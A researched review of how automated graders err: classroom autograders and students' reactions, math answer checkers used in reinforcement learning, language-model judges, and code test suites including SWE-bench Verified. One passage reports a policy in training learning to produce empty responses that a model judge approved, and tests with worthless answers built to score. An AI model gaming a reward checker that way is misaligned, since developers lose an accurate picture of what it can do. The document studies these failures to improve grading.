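A designer can reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by leaving doubtful cases to a person. Schneider and colleagues use two cutoffs. The program accepts answers above the upper one, rejects answers below the lower one and sends the rest to the teacher. When they required 90% accuracy for acceptances and 95% for rejections, the program graded 62% of the answers. When they required 98% accuracy for acceptances and did not let it reject any answers, it graded slightly more than 10%.

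Cvengros and Kortemeyer kept the model's mark only when it gave at least half credit, so the model graded 47% of the answers. Of the marks kept, 11% were too low, down from 24% without the filter, but 25% were too high, up from 14%. The filter sends low scores to a person, so it catches harsh marks but keeps most of the generous ones.

Almost all the failures in these studies are systematic, because they depend on an answer's notation, wording or content, or on a flaw in the question's answer key. Model graders also add some noise. When o4-mini graded the same chemistry exams more than once, a student's total typically differed by about 2 points out of 60 between two runs. The systematic failures fall into ten types.

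| Type | What happens | Error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | The grader reads something other than what the student meant | false negative | x^9/4 read as x⁹ divided by 4 | Sangwin |
| Equivalent form | The answer matches the key in meaning but not in notation or wording | false negative | "odd or even" | Hsu and colleagues |
| Unforeseen answer | The answer is correct, but nobody put it in the key | false negative | an anatomy answer that shares no words with other correct ones | Bernard and colleagues |
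| Unstated demand | The grader requires something the task didn't specify | false negative | a test that fixes where equal numbers go in a tree | Wrenn and colleagues |
| Surface match | A wrong answer shares words or symbols with a right one | false positive | "contract av valves closed" | Bernard and colleagues |
| Loose tolerance | The grader allows too large a difference from the key | false positive | 7/80 accepted for 7/40 | Schneider and colleagues |
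| Thin tests | No test triggers the bug | false positive | half of the faulty MapReduce programs passed | Wrenn and colleagues |
| Wrong method | Faulty reasoning leads to the right result | false positive | a vertical line with gradient 0 | Sangwin |
| Built to score | Somebody constructs a worthless answer that triggers acceptance | false positive | "nswvtnvakgxpm" | Ding and colleagues |
| Wrong key | The stored answer or the human mark is mistaken | both | "treue" stored for "true" | Schneider and colleagues |

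## How students respond to wrong marks

In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied how a grader's mistakes affect students, which its error rate alone doesn't show. They worked with the Illinois programming course, where students explain short pieces of Python code in plain English. They gave students a mixture of right and wrong marks, then tested them on altered versions of the same problems.

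### An experiment with wrong marks

Forty students took part through an online survey and 30 through a video interview. The researchers excluded a few for reasons such as failing attention checks or using outside sources, which left 36 surveys and 29 interviews. Survey students answered six practice problems and interviewees answered eight. To produce enough grading errors, the researchers set the marks on four of the problems in advance, marking two right and two wrong whatever the student wrote. The course's usual grader marked the rest. Students saw some model answers with each mark, and learned about the preset marks only at the end.

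The second round used the same problems with small changes, such as "<" in place of ">". Students got no marks this time, but each correct answer earned a small cash bonus. Researchers judged every answer by hand, which gave them 216 pairs of practice and test answers from the surveys and 232 from the interviews.

The study is a quasi-experiment because a false positive requires a wrong answer, and researchers can't assign students to write one. Students who answer wrongly tend to know less, so they would do worse on the test whatever mark they got. Li and colleagues therefore compared wrong answers that were marked correct with wrong answers that were marked wrong, and compared correct answers in the same way. Their statistical models adjusted for the student, the problem, the order of the problems, the student's confidence and the grade the student expected in the course. The table gives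 the estimated chance of a correct test answer.

| Practice answer | Setting | After an accurate mark | After a mistaken mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | interview | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Wrong | survey | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Correct | interview | 67.1% | 61.7% (not a significant difference) |
| Correct | survey | 67.0% | 36.3% |

False positives harmed students in both settings, partly because a student who sees a right mark has little reason to read on. Survey students spent an average of 4.8 seconds on the feedback after an accurate rejection, and 1.4 seconds less after a false positive. False positives also cut the estimated chance that students would realise their answer was wrong, from 75% to 20% in the survey and from 73% to 37% in the interviews. Some interviewees read the model answers and still concluded that their own wrong answer was "similar". In the survey, estimated test scores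 fell further for stronger students, from 45% to 19% for those expecting an A and from 24% to 11% for the others.

There is less evidence on false negatives, because the survey produced only 19. Students gave a correct test answer after 6 of the 19, compared with 44 of the 57 correct answers that the grader accepted. The gap is large, but 19 cases are too few to estimate its size precisely.

It is also unclear why false negatives did no measurable harm in the interviews. Students in both settings spent longer on the feedback after a false negative, and many concluded that their correct answer was wrong, but neither response explained who did worse later. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the interviewer protected students by asking them to explain why they thought each answer was right or wrong.

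### Sound understanding, worse wording

Across the two settings, students wrote 56 correct answers that were marked wrong. In 23 of these cases, the student then answered the altered problem incorrectly, though all but one of those 23 answers still showed a correct understanding of the code. Usually, the student had tried to reword the answer and made it too vague to earn credit.

After the grader marked a correct answer wrong, one interviewee studied the model answers and decided that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary. The phrase specified the code's input, which the course required. The student later got an altered version of the problem wrong for failing to specify an input.

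This is the closest the classroom evidence comes to showing that learners give up correctness to suit a grader. The students changed the form of their answers in response to a mistaken mark, and the new form was worse. They lost precise wording, which the course counted as part of a correct answer, but not the ability to read code. They were also only guessing at what the grader accepted, and some guessed wrong.

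Students also gave 24 wrong test answers after the grader had correctly accepted their practice answer, but Li and colleagues don't report how many of those showed a sound understanding, so the finding lacks a comparison. If students who know the material often word their answers vaguely, the false negatives may not have caused all of the vague wording.

False positives led to more serious mistakes. In about 60% of the wrong test answers that followed one, the student repeated the earlier mistake or made additional ones. (The percentage is approximate because Li and colleagues count 91 such answers, while their table of results implies 83.) They conclude that a grader used for practice should accept fewer wrong answers, even if it then rejects more correct ones. The course's instructor had chosen to accept more wrong answers in order to reject fewer correct ones.

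### Writing for the grader

Students also adjust to a grader over a semester. Hsu and colleagues surveyed 49 students in the same course in spring 2020 and interviewed another 22. More than three quarters believed the grader looked for keywords. They were partly right, but hardly anyone realised that some words counted against an answer.

Most interviewees had formed their theory of how the grader worked by comparing their own answers with the model answers. Of the 22, 13 said they had learned to write for the grader by imitating the model answers and noticing what worked. Half thought technical terms scored better, such as "concatenate" rather than "combine words". Four tried to memorise model answers or keywords in case the same question came up again. One student wrote long answers to fit in as many keywords as possible, although longer answers usually scored lower. Another understood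 the concepts but said of the homework, "I kind of felt like it was just a guessing game."

These students guessed, on average, that the grader rejected correct work 48% of the time, but the actual rate was 10%. A student who overestimates this rate will tend to blame the wording when the content is wrong.

*Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier exam in the course, in which students had three attempts at a question and were told after each one whether the grader had accepted it. After a mistaken rejection, 57% of the new answers only reworded the old one and the rest changed its meaning, while after an accurate rejection 42% were only rewordings.

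Every student whose correct first answer the grader rejected got credit in the end, most of them on the second attempt. Among students who wrote a correct answer at some point, the share without credit fell by about two thirds, from 6.8% on the first attempt to 2.3% after three. Even when a false negative is systematic, a student who finds another wording can still get credit. Among students who never wrote a correct answer, the extra attempts also raised the share who got credit, from 14.9% to 32.9%.

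Students could also appeal. Of the 203 who ended without credit, 69 appealed, and 4 of them had been right, as had 3 of the 134 who didn't appeal. Azad and colleagues conclude that students can't reliably tell when the grader has made a mistake, but the appeals are a weak test of this because only seven mistakes remained.

Telling students how a grader works seems to change their opinion of it more than their answers. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They told 81 students that it judged overall meaning rather than particular words and was occasionally wrong, so a rejected answer might only need rewording. They told another 74 only that an AI was grading them. The informed group rated the grader as more accurate, but the two groups did about equally well on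 a test afterwards, though the activity was too short to show much learning. Of the informed group's comments on bad experiences, about a quarter still called the grader too strict, nearly the same share as in the other group.

### Resubmitting until the tests pass

When attempts are unlimited and carry no penalty, students can use the grader in place of their own judgement. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Students worked in pairs on a project graded by 42 tests, and only their best submission counted. Many made small changes and resubmitted to see how the grade changed. The instructors concluded that these students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

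The next semester, the instructors introduced a penalty for drops in a pair's grade from one submission to the next. The pair permanently lost half the size of each drop except the largest. The average number of submissions per pair fell from 9.0 to 4.6, and about a third of the students who answered a survey said they now tested their own code more. The median grade fell only from 97% to 96%, but the mean fell from 92% to 82%.

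Baniassad and colleagues suspect that free resubmission had inflated the earlier grades, but the penalty also made students cautious. Twelve groups said they stopped at 90–95% to avoid risking a drop, and another missed the deadline while hesitating. The instructors had also dropped a 12-hour wait between grade checks, stopped giving marks for test coverage and supplied some basic tests. Comparing two semesters can't separate these causes, and the study never directly measured whether heavy resubmitters understood less.

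### How far the comparison with models holds

A policy in training resembles these resubmitting students because it makes many attempts and the marks determine what it does next. It differs in what it receives besides the mark, whether it can doubt the mark, how many marks shape each change, and what the mark changes.

A student who gets a wrong mark usually gets some explanation. At Illinois this included model answers, so a student could copy the accepted wording after seeing it once. In standard RLVR, the policy receives only a number. It can move towards an accepted form only if some of its rollouts already use that form. If none do, it learns nothing from the problem. But in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025) followed 199 students at five American community colleges and found that they never opened 28% of their feedback pages. After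 an imperfect submission, students raised their score on the next try 38% of the time if they had opened the feedback and 34% if they hadn't.

Students can also decide that the grader is wrong, whereas the training algorithm uses every reward as given. Students who noticed that they had got credit for a wrong answer (a false positive) did better on the test than those who didn't. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit from noticing that a correct answer had been marked wrong (a false negative), so the ability to doubt a mark may protect students less than one would expect.

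The number of marks behind each change probably matters more. The student who dropped "from list x" drew a false conclusion from a single rejection. A policy is much less likely to do this, because each update combines the marks on many rollouts. If answers with the phrase earn credit more often than answers without it, training will favour the phrase, even if the checker wrongly rejects one of them. Averaging doesn't help when a checker rejects the same notation every time, since each of those marks pushes the policy away from that notation. A policy should therefore learn fewer false rules than students do about what its checker accepts, and conform to the checker more closely.

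The last difference matters most for whether a learner keeps its understanding. The Illinois students could change their wording and still know what the code did, but a training update acts on reasoning and notation together. In the earlier example, where five correct rollouts gave a fraction and three a decimal, the update mainly changes the notation if all eight used the same reasoning. If the three decimals came from a different method, such as counting the numbers that don't qualify and subtracting, the update would also make that method less likely, even though it is sound.

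## Answer checkers in mathematics

A math checker applies the same steps to every answer, so if it mishandles a notation once, it will usually do so every time. Most checkers are programs with hand-written rules. Developers also use language models to judge answers that the rules can't handle, and these models make different mistakes.

### From response to mark

Suppose the answer key is 1/3 and a model's response ends with 12/36 in a box. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{12}{36}` prints as a fraction. A rule-based checker processes this code in four steps.

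The checker first extracts the contents of the answer box. A response that hits the length limit before reaching the box gets no reward. The exam reader in Grabowski's study similarly missed letters written outside their cells. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu team that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

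The checker then normalises the text by deleting or standardising details that its programmer considered irrelevant, such as spaces. A missing rule produces false negatives. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples, including a checker that rejected "n" when the key was "N=n" and 18.8 when the key was 18.8°. An overly broad rule can produce false positives. If the checker deletes all units, 18.8 matches 18.8°, but 5 metres also matches 5 kilometres.

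Next, the checker parses the text into a mathematical object such as a number, a formula or a set. This step can produce the wrong object, as when the homework system AIM read a student's x^9/4 as x⁹ divided by 4. It can also fail completely if the answer contains ordinary words. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the key is "Any odd number of participants" and the model's answer is "odd".

Finally, the checker compares the two objects. A comparison of values accepts 12/36 for 1/3, but a checker with weaker parsing may reject it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two harder cases. In the first, the answer is the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon meet, and the key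 is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". The checker rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same quantity written out. In the second, it rejected 45° when the key was π/4. The two are equal only if π/4 is an angle in radians, which is clear from the question, but a rule-based checker normally compares the answers without reading the question.

None of the four steps checks the reasoning. On the earlier problem about numbers divisible by 3 or 4, a model would get full marks for the correct answer, 1/2, even if it argued that the fraction must be 1/2 because every number either is or isn't divisible.

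### Testing checkers on rewritten keys

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers when it compared each one with itself. The company attributed the failures to problems parsing LaTeX. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) later investigated which kinds of answer cause such failures.

Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 answer keys, 2,000 of them synthetic. Most of the transformations preserve an answer's meaning by construction, such as adding a space or turning 1/2 into 2/4. Rejecting one of these rewrites is therefore a false negative, and nobody needs to judge the answer by hand. Other transformations change the meaning, for instance by adding 1, so accepting the result is a false positive. Four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts.

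Xin counted a rejection as a failure only if the checker was meant to handle that kind of rewrite, so each checker's acceptance rate covers a somewhat different set of correct rewrites. The rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The last column of the table gives all four rates for the same set, calculated using the rejection rates that Xin gives for the rewrites left out.

| Configuration | Accepted, of rewrites it was meant to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 correct rewrites |
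|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% of 28,570 | about 87% |
| Three-stage checker (string, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% of 31,266 | 87.3% |
| Hugging Face's Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (its default) | 79.9% of 31,266 | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% of 22,953 | about 42% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it rejected all the sets and unreduced fractions, which Xin had not counted against it. The two configurations of Math-Verify, a single software library, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A paper that reports using Math-Verify without naming the configuration therefore omits a setting that can change its results.

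The three-stage checker accepted every correct rewrite it processed. All its failures were crashes or similar errors, more than half of them on unreduced fractions. Xin treats these failures as a different defect from rejecting a correct answer, and a programmer would fix them differently. But if a crash scores 0 in training, the three-stage checker and the string normaliser give almost identical marks on these rewrites.

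Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. It could accept `\frac{1}{2}` and reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the main problem is careless text cleaning, which is easy to fix, rather than difficult mathematics.

However, the 93.0% figure partly reflects the choice of rewrites. About half of the correct rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, while only 634 involved sets. The default configuration rejected the two types at similar rates, 37.2% for spacing and punctuation and 37.5% for sets. Real responses contain these variations in different proportions. In many, the full stop comes after the box, so a checker that extracts only the box's contents leaves it out. Xin acknowledges that the audit can't show how much any model's score would change.

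### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The three-stage checker also made a systematic false positive. Its number stage accepts an answer if

|answer − key| ≤ 0.0001 × |key|

This is a relative tolerance, so the permitted error grows with the key. If the key is 500, the answer may be off by 0.05, and the checker rejects 501. If the key is 9,999, the margin is 0.9999, so the checker still rejects a whole number that is off by one. If the key is 10,000, the margin is 1, and the checker accepts 10,001.

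Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The three-stage checker rejected every one it judged when the answer key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate on these answers was 16.0%, but that rate depends mainly on how many of the keys were 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected all the off-by-one answers.

A tolerance of this kind suits measurements and rounded decimals but not counting problems. For example, there are 10,001 whole numbers from 5,000 to 15,000 inclusive. A model that makes the common mistake of just subtracting gets 10,000, and this checker would accept it. There are 2,598,960 possible five-card poker hands. The margin for that answer is almost 260, so the checker would accept 518 wrong whole numbers along with the right one.

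### How often checkers reject real answers

Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answer more than 250,000 math problems four times each. They then marked the responses with a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. Of the responses that gave an answer in a box, the checker marked about 226,000 wrong.

Two language models then reviewed these rejections, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both approved it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. On one collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

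The most common cause of these errors was natural language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and then notation. The errors fall into 31 types. For example, checkers rejected "k < −5" because the key gave the interval (−∞, −5), 1 + √19 and 1 − √19 because the key gave 1 ± √19, and the right pairs of numbers because they were in a different order.

Some of the 31 types, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, depend on a lenient idea of what counts as the same answer. These are approximations, so a checker that requires the same mathematical object is right to reject them unless the problem allowed rounding. Xu and colleagues don't say how many of the 87,000 answers were of this kind.

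The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, not the false-negative rate. The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly states that the problem affects "over 38% of model-generated responses". The model gave more than a million responses, so the 87,000 correct answers that were rejected are less than 9% of them. The study doesn't report how many correct answers the checker accepted, but if it was 700,000, the false-negative rate would be 87,000 out of 787,000, or about 11%.

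Huang and colleagues measured the false-negative rate more directly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math collections and sampled answers from several models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each answer with the key, and its judgments closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers accepted, for three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The last column is from a separate test on science and other subjects.

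| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The false-negative rate is 100% minus recall. The VERL checker did worst, probably because it mostly compares strings and doesn't interpret LaTeX. Huang and colleagues quote an average recall of 86%, but that figure matches only the VERL checker. The other two average 92% and 93% on mathematics.

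Both kinds of figure can also be calculated from their results for the same checker and model. Math-Verify rejected about 7% of the correct math answers. The researchers also tried random guessing on the rejected answers to see how hard they were to judge. Guesses of "correct" were right 17% of the time, so roughly 17% of the rejections were mistakes. A reader who took the 17% for a false-negative rate would think the checker rejected correct answers more than twice as often as it did.

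All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on mathematics, meaning that nearly every answer they accepted was correct. They could still have accepted more than 1% of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a checker accepts 850 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 850 out of 858, or 99%, but its false-positive rate is 8%. For a checker with fixed error rates, precision is higher when more of the model's answers are correct.

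Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted only 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, a much lower share than for weaker models. They attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers tend to be harder to compare. If so, a checker that looks adequate at the start of training could reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

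### Language models as checkers

A language model can recognise that 45° equals π/4 by using the context and converting the units. Some developers use a general-purpose model as the judge, while others train one specifically to check answers.

Huang and colleagues tested several small models on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, accepted 51% of the correct answers among them, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct. For general-verifier, a model trained for checking, the figures were 86% and 90%. About 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but that figure covers all answers. The models were tested on harder cases, because the rules had already accepted the easy ones.

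Models don't always recognise more correct answers than rules do. On the full set of answers, Qwen2.5-7B accepted about the same share of correct ones as Math-Verify. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted only 72–78%, because small models can overthink simple comparisons. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues on 500 problems from MATH, as Gupta and Joshi report it, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so it did worse on both. (Xin credits Cai and colleagues with a false-negative rate near 38%, but that number looks like Xu and colleagues' share of mistaken rejections.)

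Model checkers can also accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed because the policy had learned to produce short, empty responses that the judge approved. They then tested judges with ten such responses, which were either bare symbols or stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, so every acceptance was a false positive. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

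Larger judges sometimes accepted more empty responses than smaller ones. On a benchmark of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5 accepted 9.0% of the empty responses at 7 billion parameters and 51.4% at 72 billion. Models trained for checking usually did better, but one of them, general-verifier, accepted one kind of empty response on 66.8% of the MATH problems. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judges on 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences labelled as wrong, and these judges accepted almost none of the empty test responses.

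Huang and colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different result for one of the same judges. They tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on about 470 math problems. In their main results, which cover six of those kinds, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the answers of each kind. The prompts may explain much of the difference. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues showed general-purpose judges only the answer key and the submitted answer, without the question, and told them to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question makes judges much harder to fool. If the prompts do explain the difference, a developer can't assume that a judge will be as reliable with a different prompt.

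A checker can become more accurate on ordinary answers and still accept more worthless ones. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers, its recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But its acceptance of one type of misleading text also rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%. Judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and two of them accepted no more than 1.1% of the worthless answers in any of the main categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a judge's written reasoning, so judges that write none are less exposed to it.

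Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe a checker that works without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking became stronger. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

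### Models that mostly reject

Some model checkers have the opposite problem. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models, which give each response a numerical score without comparing it with an answer key. They used a cutoff to turn each score into a right-or-wrong mark. For the test, they took correct answers to 1,494 grade-school word problems and made half of them wrong by changing numbers in the answers.

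NVIDIA's AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The other reward model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones. These rates depend partly on the cutoff the researchers chose. Wrong solutions made by changing a number in a finished solution can contain an obvious contradiction, while a policy's own mistakes may be more consistent and therefore harder to catch.

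A judge with an answer key can also be too strict if the key is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied general-knowledge questions, for which a list of reference answers often omits some correct ones. A language model given only this list rejected 19.8% of correct answers and accepted 2.7% of wrong ones. Exact string matching was stricter: in an earlier sample, it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

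Whether a model checker errs towards accepting or rejecting depends on its training, its prompt, its cutoff and whether it has a complete answer key.

### Classroom failures in math checkers

All ten types of classroom grading failure can also occur in math checkers. The examples for thin tests and wrong methods show only that these errors are possible, and the surface-match example comes from general-knowledge questions rather than math.

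| Type | How it happens in a math checker | Error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | Extraction or parsing loses the answer | false negative | Math-Verify's default configuration accepted only 40% of correct answers that began with "The answer is" | Xin |
| Equivalent form | The rules don't connect two notations | false negative | k < −5 rejected for (−∞, −5) | Xu and colleagues |
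| Unforeseen answer | Recognising the answer requires context that the rules don't use | false negative | 45° rejected for π/4 | Huang and colleagues |
| Unstated demand | The checker requires lowest terms, but the problem doesn't | false negative | 12/36 rejected for 1/3 | Cai and colleagues |
| Surface match | The checker accepts any answer that contains the key | false positive | 2 of 26 wrong answers accepted | Feng and colleagues |
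| Loose tolerance | The permitted error grows with the key | false positive | 10,001 accepted for 10,000 | Xin |
| Thin tests | The checker compares two formulas at only a few points | false positive | \|x\| accepted for x after trying only positive values | constructed example |
| Wrong method | The checker ignores the reasoning | false positive | "divisible or not, so 1/2" | constructed example |
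| Built to score | A judging model approves a response with no content | false positive | bare symbols and stock opening phrases | Zhao and colleagues |
| Wrong key | The stored answer is mistaken | both | three wrong keys found while reviewing rejections | Xu and colleagues |

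## Tests as graders of code

A code checker runs a program on stored inputs and compares each output with the expected one. It usually gives a reward of 1 only if every output matches.

A function usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. A test can also fail a correct program by checking for something the task never asked for.

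### A wrong program that passes and a correct one that fails

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns two entries that add up to 10. The author of the task stores three tests:

| Input | Stored output |
|---|---|
| [1, 4, 6, 9] | (1, 9) |
| [2, 3, 7] | (3, 7) |
| [8, 0, 2] | (8, 2) |

One model submits this program:

```
def find_pair(numbers):
    for x in numbers:
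        if 10 - x in numbers:
            return (x, 10 - x)
```

The function passes all three tests, but it is wrong. Given [5, 3, 7], it looks for a partner for 5, finds the same 5 again and returns (5, 5). None of the tests contains a 5, so none of them triggers the bug.

Another model submits a program that records each number it reads and stops when the current number completes a pair with an earlier one. This program is correct and much faster on long lists. On [1, 4, 6, 9], it returns (4, 6) when it reaches 6, but the stored output is (1, 9), so the program fails. If both programs appeared in the same training group, the update would make the wrong one more likely and the correct one less likely.

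A correct program can also fail over small details. It might return (9, 1) when the test expects (1, 9), even though the task allows either order, or use a function name other than the one the tests call. In contests, where programs print their results as text, an extra space can make a correct program fail if the checker compares the output character by character.

The test's author could avoid most of these rejections by checking that the two numbers come from different places in the list and add up to 10. This takes a separate judging program for each problem. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,600 competition problems and found that 25.4% needed one.

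### Too few tests, and invalid ones

For years, researchers measured coding ability with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. HumanEval has an average of 10 tests per exercise and MBPP has 3, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a language model and automatically altered existing inputs to produce about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval. Gupta and Joshi report that models' scores fell by up to 19.3–28.9% on the expanded test set.

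The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a version of the new HumanEval suite that was 47 times smaller, with about 17 tests per exercise. It caught nearly as many wrong programs as the full suite.

Competition problems need harder tests, but contest sites rarely publish theirs. DeepMind therefore generated extra tests for CodeContests, its training set of competition problems, by altering existing inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that adding these tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the false-positive rate from 62% to 4%.

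Even after that improvement, the tests accept many slow programs. According to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests give the right outputs but are too slow for the contests' own tests. In one problem they describe, a program must compute the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root and adds up the steps. In a random tree the walks are short, so the program finishes quickly. If the tree is a single chain of 100,000 nodes, the walks take about 5 billion steps in total. Random tests almost never include such a chain, so they accept the slow program.

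Altering inputs blindly can also break the rules of the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that only 67.1% of the CodeContests tests were valid. In one of their examples, a program must order items so that each comes after the items it depends on. If the altered input contains a loop of dependencies, no such order exists, and the stored output is whatever the reference program printed. A correct program then fails the test if it prints something else or crashes. Wrenn and colleagues found the same fault in students' tests.

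Invalid inputs can also produce false positives, so adding tests does not reliably make a suite better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues had a language model write two programs for each problem, one to generate inputs and a validator to reject inputs that break the problem's rules. *AutoCode* (2025) describes the same two roles, with varied inputs catching more wrong programs and the validator keeping correct programs from being failed on invalid inputs.

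### Mistakes in the extended tests

Researchers often treat the longer test suites as the truth when they measure the shorter ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, checked whether they deserve it. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each MBPP exercise from a small coding model and ran them on both the original tests and the extra ones. Of the solutions that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra tests. (This is a share of the accepted programs, not the false-positive rate.)

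Zhang then examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests, and so earned a reward in training, but failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were definitely wrong. Zhang first put the share at 68.84% but lowered it after finding more faults in the extra tests. Many of the programs come from a few exercises, so the uncertainty range is wide, from about 36% to 61%. The shares for two other small models were 45% and 63%, though Zhang checked the second model's programs less thoroughly.

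Most of the remaining programs failed because a test was faulty or the exercise left something unspecified. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The expected outputs in the extra tests come from a reference solution that mistakenly keeps the latest run instead of the longest. For "Aaa" it gives 0, but the right answer is 1. The expected output is wrong in 48 of the 102 extra tests, so no correct program can pass.

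Other exercises have subtler faults. In one, the program must drop names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also drops names with a capital after the first letter, so a program that follows the instruction fails 38 of 111 tests. In another, the program must check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced. One of the extra tests supplies an empty expression, a case the exercise doesn't cover, and 60 of the 81 programs that failed the extra tests failed only that one.

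The reference solutions for HumanEval have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of them are wrong.

### Tests borrowed from real software projects

Developers now train and evaluate coding agents on much larger tasks. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the patch must pass two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, and checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and checks whether the patch has broken anything else.

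The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can depend on details the report never mentions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that looked fair as SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

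In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to produce a diagram tool that can read type annotations in Python code. The original programmers happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so any patch without a function of that name fails even if it works.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. In one task, the original fix dealt with three reports about a mathematical function, but the description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

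OpenAI audited tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% of audited tasks found to be flawed overstates the share in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more.

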